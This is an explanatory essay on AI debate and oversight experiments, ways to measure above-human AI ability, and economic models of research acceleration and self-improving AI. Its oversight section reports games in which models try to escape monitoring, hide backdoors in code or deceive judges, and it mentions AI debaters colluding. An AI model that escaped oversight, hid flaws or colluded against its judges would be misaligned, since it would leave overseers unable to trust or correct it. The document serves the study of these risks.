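The first successful experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In studies by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate in both studies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with a single human adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

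These comparisons may overstate debate's advantage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of it came from the debaters finding the right quotation. They add that a single adviser is easy to beat when it is forced to defend an answer it would not have chosen. In 2024, Kenton and others tested weak AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer by themselves.

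Later studies measured how much debate improves on people's existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 507 human decisions about 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides.

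| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser didn't. But the judges in the later study chose between two statements, so their 57.6% accuracy after debate was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

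AI judges gave mixed results. Without any prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles with help from a critic. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a critic has to be more capable than the judge to be useful.

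A more capable judge can still make the mistake it is supposed to catch. In the small study *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive model praised a bug in a program that handled intervals. That model solved the same task in only one of three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the bug. A cheaper model solved the task every time and was harder to fool.

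### When the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight would work as the stronger system's lead grows. They had many language models play each other at four games, in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They measured each model's general ability with an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about 10 games in 11. For each game, they fitted lines relating skill on each side to general ability.

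They used these lines to model a chain of supervision. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which must succeed. If each of five checks has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds, using the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer.

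| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a program with a hidden malfunction | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chance of success falls further for stronger systems. Debate's 51.7% success rate looks by far the best, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time, so it is close to no oversight. The underlying results were more encouraging, because more capable judges were more accurate and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. These are simplified games, and the models tried to deceive only because they were instructed to, so the percentages are not forecasts for an ASI.

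In all these tests of judging answers, the experimenters knew the right answers, which they needed to score the judges. Nobody has shown that debate leads people to the truth on a question that no expert can answer, and nobody could score a direct test of this. Researchers could use questions that later events will settle, such as the results of experiments still under way, but that would again be testing by outcome.

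### Why a convinced judge is weak evidence

A judge may find an argument convincing only because the persuader is skilled. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

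The AI system's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

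Policy questions have no known correct answers, so this experiment can't show that AI led anyone to a wrong conclusion. Debate is meant to supply an opponent who objects to false claims, which this experiment lacked, but people can still be misled when there is one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. Judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that did this, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, which may have enlarged the effect. Training a system to win debates would similarly select for persuasive tricks.

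Limits on length may help because they take away the advantage of saying more, and Kenton and colleagues needed them to keep their critic under control. But they also leave less room to explain a difficult point. Time may help too, though not for a judge who has to decide at the end of a debate. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

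### What people could verify from a superintelligence

People could check many of an ASI's practical claims without its help. If it designed a battery, they could charge it and measure how long it lasted. They could compare its weather forecasts with the weather, and run a trial to see whether its drug relieved a common disease. They would not need to understand the design or trust the designer, as long as the test was quick, repeatable and safe to fail, and the product could not behave differently during the test than in normal use. Some larger claims can be reduced to tests like these. A government that doubts a proposed school reform, for instance, could introduce it in 50 towns chosen at random and compare them with 50 others.

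People would probably need other AI systems to check work that is too large to inspect, such as a program of ten million lines or the safety analysis of a new reactor. An AI critic could point them to the one function or calculation that looks wrong, which they could then examine themselves. This would work only if the critic could find the flaw and had a reason to report it. Two copies of the same ASI may miss the same flaw, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AI debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. To catch an ASI's subtlest mistakes, a critic may also have to be nearly as capable as the ASI, and people would then have to decide whether to trust the critic.

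With present methods, people can't verify a claim if they can't observe its consequences in time and no debater can show them the deciding fact. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that nobody ever reveals, where two debaters could argue forever about whether it came up heads. A claim about how a treaty would affect the risk of war over a century has the same problem, as does the claim that an engineered organism will never cause a catastrophe in the wild. An ASI might be right about both. People could act on its advice because it had been right before, but they would not have checked the claim itself.

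## How to measure ability above the human level

Most tests of AI compare a system's answers with answers people already have. This works as long as the people who wrote the test know more than the system does. Once a system can answer everything they can, it scores 100%, and so would a system ten times more capable. Researchers then call the test saturated.

Even a scale designed for superintelligence can have this ceiling. Chojecki caps each of the ten scores in his scale at a reference level, such as the performance of an expert team. A system that did twice as well as the team would get the same score as the team.

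### When a test runs out

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and kept 48 of them private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best score that month as 6.3%, or three problems. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

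Wolf writes that FrontierMath problems take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. A perfect score therefore shows that a system can do a few days of expert work, but not whether it could do work that would take an expert ten years.

Errors in the answer key can make a test's scores unreliable even before they reach 100%. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. A weak system that disagrees with the key is probably wrong, but when a system that solves nearly everything disagrees, the error may be in the key.

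### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Each model attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals do most of the same tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve that can be written as:

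P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The estimate is reliable only if the test includes tasks longer than *h*. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, a model completes 16 of 20 such tasks, and β is 1. The formula gives a horizon of 64 hours. If the model completes one more, the horizon rises to 91 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Results had already become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*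 (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

In November, METR introduced a test with much longer tasks, which can measure higher levels of ability, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

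The longer a task is, the harder it is to measure how long people take to do it. Few people will spend months on a test problem, and some of those who try will fail. METR already had tasks that no human tester had completed, so it had to estimate their times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

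Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans also don't correspond to equal increases in its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

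METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can grade, which much real work lacks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes AI look far more capable than it is, and he points to OpenAI's internal data. By autumn 2026, the company's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

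This is far from a 50% success rate on week-long tasks, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, so a task that takes them a week may take much less time for someone who knows the project. OpenAI's staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

METR has begun testing judgement as well. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People can grade such work as long as their own judgement is better than the system's. If an AI system had better judgement than the staff, they might reject its best designs. A task that no person could ever finish has no human completion time, so a time horizon cannot measure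 what it would require.

### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems can test an AI without an answer key if a machine can check the solutions. But news that AI has solved one is hard to interpret. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Terence Tao's complaint that only AI's successes get announced, so nobody knows how many problems the systems attempted. Companies also often don't disclose how much the computing cost or how much mathematicians helped.

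FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch's newer test, fixes its testing conditions in advance. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. He selected the ones he considered hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 statements to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model gets one attempt at each statement, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help.

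In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved five problems at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem but in only one of three at another, so a model can fail on a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve.

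By 29 October, people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the set's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions may appear in later models' training data. Epoch can exclude the solved problems when it compares such models, but each exclusion leaves fewer problems, probably the harder ones.

A low score may also reflect how much work it takes to write proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof filled 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. A high score wouldn't necessarily mean a model had new ideas, since a small change to a known method may be enough to solve a famous problem. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single insight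 might solve several of them.

The score also has no human baseline. Mathematicians have worked on many of these problems for decades, but nobody has tested how many a group of mathematicians could solve with 72 hours for each. Solving two of the 68 in those conditions may well be superhuman, but the test can't show by how much.

Epoch has a second set of open problems, each solved by finding an object such as a curve with unusual properties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that a program written for each problem checks any proposed answer, so the proof checker Lean isn't needed. But if the object doesn't exist, no system can pass. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect mathematician might score only 60%.

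### Ratings from head-to-head play

In a game, the opponent sets the difficulty, so nobody needs to know the best move. The physicist Arpad Elo developed a rating system for chess players on this basis. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. After each game, the rating changes by a fixed number, say 20, multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. The favourite in this example gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

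These ratings can keep rising long after programs have surpassed every human player, because programs can play one another. But a rating doesn't measure how far a player is from perfect play. A player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99 per game, so games between very unequal players provide little information. To compare a program with people, testers may need a chain of intermediate players, and errors can build up along it.

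A single number can also hide serious weaknesses. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, could beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because the attacking program would need a higher rating than KataGo, KataGo a higher rating than the amateurs, and the amateurs a higher rating than the attacking program.

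Outside games, a judge usually has to decide which of two answers is better, so the rating depends on what persuades the judge, as in a debate.

Epoch's Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to ordinary tests, treating them a little like opponents. It estimates the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models that take them. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so researchers call the method benchmark stitching. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed by 164 to 167. Genewein and colleagues consider stitching a sound basis for extrapolation, but it still requires a test that the best models partly fail.

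### Questions that the future will answer

Nobody yet knows the answer to a question about next year's inflation, so the answer can't leak into a model's training data. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Testers can ask people and AI systems the same questions and compare their average scores.

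Even an ideal forecaster can't always score zero. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 80%, which scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Since nobody knows the true chances, a system that averages 0.16 might be close to the best possible score or far from it. If chance decides most of the questions, a superintelligence might beat good human forecasters by only a small margin.

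Forecasting tests are also slow, since testers can't score a forecast for 2050 until then. A large number of questions can make the evidence from a test look stronger than it is. One recession might settle 50 questions about jobs, house prices and elections, and a system that happened to predict the recession would look good on all of them. Testers therefore need questions from many unrelated subjects.

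### Catching contradictions

A tester can find some mistakes without learning the right answer. Suppose a system gives a party a 30% chance of winning the presidency and a 40% chance of winning both the presidency and the Senate. Winning both can't be more likely than winning the presidency, so at least one forecast must be wrong by five percentage points or more, although the tester can't tell which.

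Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a strong chess program gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse over time, which can't happen because a record changes only when someone beats it.

Consistency checks work even on systems far better than the tester, but they only reveal errors, so passing them is weak evidence of ability. For example, a forecaster who treated every election as an independent fair coin toss would never contradict himself, but his forecasts would be poor. Developers could also train a system to give consistent answers without making them more accurate.

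### A test based on compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a test in *Nature Communications* that does not use people as the standard. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes superintelligence as the flawless ability to extract the key features of data and predict whatever is predictable. The test covers abstraction, predicting and generating short sequences, and inverse problems, in which a system works backwards from data to the rule that produced it.

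It rests on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A one-line program can print the first million even numbers, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses. A system that finds a short program for a sequence has found a rule and can use it to predict what comes next. Zenil sees science the same way, as replacing long lists of observations with short explanations.

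As with the Legg-Hutter score, nobody can calculate this length in general, but researchers can estimate it for short sequences. They run a very large number of small programs and count how often each output appears. The theory relates this frequency to complexity:

K(s) ≈ −log₂ m(s)

K(s) is the complexity of the sequence *s* in bits, and m(s) is the chance that a random program prints it. If one program in 1,024 prints a sequence, the estimated complexity of that sequence is 10 bits.

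The language models fell short of Zenil's standard, and some newer versions did worse than older ones. He takes this as evidence that companies optimise models for tests of human-like intelligence. An earlier version of the paper, *SuperARC* (2025), reports that the group's method, which searches for short programs, outperformed language models on short binary sequences.

The test can supply endless new questions, and its standard doesn't depend on what any person can do. But it probably doesn't measure what most people mean by superintelligence. A program that excels at short binary sequences is narrow, like a chess computer, and may be unable to design a drug or plan a building. The requirement to be flawless is also too strict, since a system could cure most diseases and still make occasional mistakes. Success at these puzzles would be better evidence of superintelligence if it also predicted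 success in science, where the data are noisy and researchers must decide what to measure. The decline in newer models' scores is a reason to doubt that it does, because AI's record in mathematics improved greatly during 2026.

### How to test for DeepMind's threshold

DeepMind's definition of ASI requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years with the tools of 2010. Nobody can run that contest, but researchers could run smaller ones. They could give 10 experts a month, 100 experts six months and 1,000 experts a year, and have an AI system work on the same problems. If the system's lead grew with the size of the team, it might also beat a much larger team, but if the lead shrank, a larger team might eventually catch up. The result would depend on extrapolation, because the largest of these contests would involve only 1,000 person-years, compared with 200,000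 for 20,000 experts working for ten years.

The contests would also have to cover many fields, chosen at random before anyone knew where the system was strong, because a few victories in mathematics wouldn't show how it performs elsewhere. To be 95% confident that a system wins in at least 95% of fields, researchers would need to see it win about 59 contests without a loss. A system that won in only 95% of fields would have less than a 5% chance of doing that (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

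Problems that large groups had failed to solve would also provide evidence. Historians could estimate how many people had worked on each, for how long and with what tools. The age of a problem is a poor substitute for that estimate. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular. Ten thousand scientists who work separately and repeat one another's failures are also weaker than the well-coordinated team in the definition. The AI system would also have to work without discoveries made after 2010.

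METR's trend can't simply be extended to work that takes 200,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 400 million hours, or 10 million times a 40-hour week. Growing from one to the other would take about 23 doublings, or seven years at 3.6 months each. But METR deliberately uses tasks that people can't easily divide among themselves, so a horizon in hours doesn't convert into the combined hours of a large team. The calculation also assumes that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty, which Fithian found to be false even for short tasks.

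Another approach is to estimate how many people an AI system is worth. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. By this measure, the agents are worth far less than a whole research field. However, the staff were guessing about their own company's product, and the agents might be essential to a team but still unable to do its work on their own.

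The stricter definition of ASI, "human obsolescence", is easier to test, because it compares a system working alone with the same system working alongside people. Epoch could run FrontierMath Erdős twice, once with the system alone and once with mathematicians available to help. If the mathematicians made no difference, the system would meet the standard for those problems, provided that it solved enough of them for a difference to show, since a system that failed every problem with or without help would produce the same result. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, so people still make a difference in AI research, at least.

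## How much faster new technology could come

If AI systems can do research, companies could soon have more researchers than the world has ever had. Technology would not necessarily advance in proportion, because extra researchers partly repeat one another's work and each advance tends to make the next one harder. Economists have a simple model of both effects, which helps show the assumptions behind the main forecasts about ASI and technology.

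### How research becomes technology

The model is a formula for how fast a technology improves:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, and c is a constant that sets how productive research is at the start. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles, unless research effort rises to compensate.

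In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research effort, they divided the main chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which of the industry's spending is counted.

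In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. According to Nintil, a later study using the same method found the same pattern outside the United States.

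Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady percentage growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling added far more transistors than the first, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for forecasts of "a century of progress", because economists usually measure a century's progress that way.

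Research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low. Chip research became 6.8% less productive each year, but chips improved by 35% a year in the same period, so β is only 6.8/35, or about 0.2. It is 3.4 for the US economy and 7.2 on one measure of corn yields. These estimates assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, they would be half as large.

Suppose research effort on chips rose tenfold overnight and stayed there. Chips would at first improve ten times as fast if λ is 1, or about three times as fast if λ is 0.5. The gain would then fade, and growth would be back to 35% a year by the time chips were 100,000 times as dense. Reaching that density would take 13 years if λ is 1, or about 20 if it is 0.5, compared with 33 at the old rate. In the economy as a whole, where β is much higher, the gain would disappear before the level of technology had doubled.

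The model doesn't include physical limits on progress. On a flat chip 100,000 times as dense as today's, each transistor would have to be no larger than an atom. But the example still shows why a single increase in research effort produces only a burst of progress. To stay ten times as fast, a field would have to keep increasing its research effort ten times as fast as before.

### What superintelligence would add to a large number of AGIs

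Running many AGIs would raise S, possibly by an enormous factor. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer (*When AI starts writing itself*) that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive the biggest innovations in AI, while a company could run thousands or millions of automated ones. Going from 50 researchers to 5 million, a 100,000-fold increase, would multiply the growth rate by 100,000 if λ is 1, by 316 if λ is 0.5, and by 10 if λ is 0.2.

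Nobody has measured λ for an increase on that scale. Bloom and colleagues say that economists don't agree on its value even for ordinary research, and that it is probably lower for a sudden increase than for a gradual one. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a widely read forecast from Situational Awareness, describes a scenario with 100,000 times as many AI researchers as a leading company employs and predicts that they would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. With that many researchers, a tenfold increase in pace corresponds to a λ of 0.2, so the forecast already assumes that much of the added effort is wasted.

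A superintelligence with better judgement about which ideas to pursue would raise c, the productivity of each researcher. This could matter more than adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, making every researcher ten times as productive has the same effect as employing a hundred times as many. But the gain from a higher c shrinks as A rises, just as the gain from a higher S does.

An ASI might also reach ideas that people never would, which could make β smaller or open up new fields where the easy discoveries have not yet been made. Cancer research is a small example of productivity rising before it falls. Bloom and colleagues found that it became more productive until the mid-1980s, after which the gain per published clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

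People have opened new fields such as electric power, semiconductors and gene editing, but research productivity across the economy still fell. To prevent this decline, an ASI would have to open new fields faster than people did. There is no evidence yet that an AI system can do this, since none has replaced an accepted theory in the natural sciences. Historical data therefore can't support a forecast that depends on ideas that open new fields, while a forecast based on more AGIs only requires research to keep working roughly as it has.

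### A century of progress in a decade

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He argues that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. Some also came decades later than they could have, because nobody had connected what was already known. He concludes that a large number of AI systems with the ability of top scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, partly because experiments take time.

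Someone could have discovered CRISPR editing earlier, but that is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, CRISPR was one of thousands of curiosities in the literature, most of which led nowhere. Amodei's factor of ten is therefore a judgement, and he presents it as one.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their argument is different and rests mainly on the amount of research AI could do. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because companies install more computers and each computer can run more copies of a given model. Once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort would soon far exceed theirs, even if it grew much more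 slowly than that.

The model shows how much research effort their forecast would need. At 4.3% a year, the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the United States, effort grows about 70-fold in a century. To fit the same progress into a decade, the field must move ten times as fast at every point. If λ is 1, that takes ten times the effort at each point, so effort must reach about 700 times its starting level by the end of the decade. If λ is 0.5, it must reach about 7,000 times. AI research effort that started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year would pass 7,000 times its starting level in less than three years.

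So the forecast holds despite heavy duplication and the historical fall in research productivity. The weaker assumption is that AI thinking can replace every kind of research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort, S, by total spending on research, which includes laboratories, materials and equipment as well as salaries, so 7,000 times as many thinkers with the same number of laboratories would not amount to 7,000 times the research effort.

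Genewein and colleagues, who cite MacAskill and Moorhouse, decline to predict a pace. They describe two opposing exponential processes, in which AI adds to research while progress becomes harder. A small difference between the two can determine whether research speeds up or slows down. For example, suppose AI multiplies a field's pace by 1.30 each year while growing difficulty divides it by 1.25. After 20 years, the field moves at about 2.2 times its original pace. If difficulty instead divides the pace by 1.35, the field slows to less than half its original pace. Nobody can measure either rate that precisely in the first few years, and both may change. As Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* notes, the DeepMind researchers still think the possibility of reaching ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".

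### When AI improves AI

AI research could progress differently from other fields because AI systems doing it would improve themselves. Economists and AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

The model gives a simple test. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing can achieve. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles as well. Replacing S with A in the formula gives

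growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

and growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress gradually dies away even though AI is doing all the work. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from automation alone.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, express the same condition as a "return to R&D", *r*. If doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. A runaway needs *r* to be above 1, which is possible even when research productivity is falling. Chip density doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5, but chips could not design their own successors.

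If each doubling takes 13% less time than the last and the first takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in under eight years, which no real system could achieve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and that the time each cycle of the loop takes is critical. If developers need at least a month to train and test each new system, they can produce at most 12 generations a year, however clever the systems are, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

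### Whether the condition holds

At present, people and AI systems do AI research together, so the simple test doesn't apply directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing. In their model, it requires

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficient algorithms) > 1

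They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, giving a value of 6.5. The second factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

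Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model gains. Anthropic's leading models gained 16 points from early 2025 to mid-2026, and its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive 9% gains would produce. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the effect. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point.

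The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of development, instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's nine authors, calls the calculation very loose and says the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it may understate how much the latest models contribute.

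The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough, which a modest improvement in AI would provide.

Progress can be very fast without meeting the condition for self-amplification, because companies keep adding computers and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes the reverse case, in which a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration because the early effect is small. Improvements that spread between companies can also make the whole industry self-amplifying when no single company is.

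Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration could end early. As in Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, it can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived "growth spurts" because AI helps more with tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than with designing a new kind of model.

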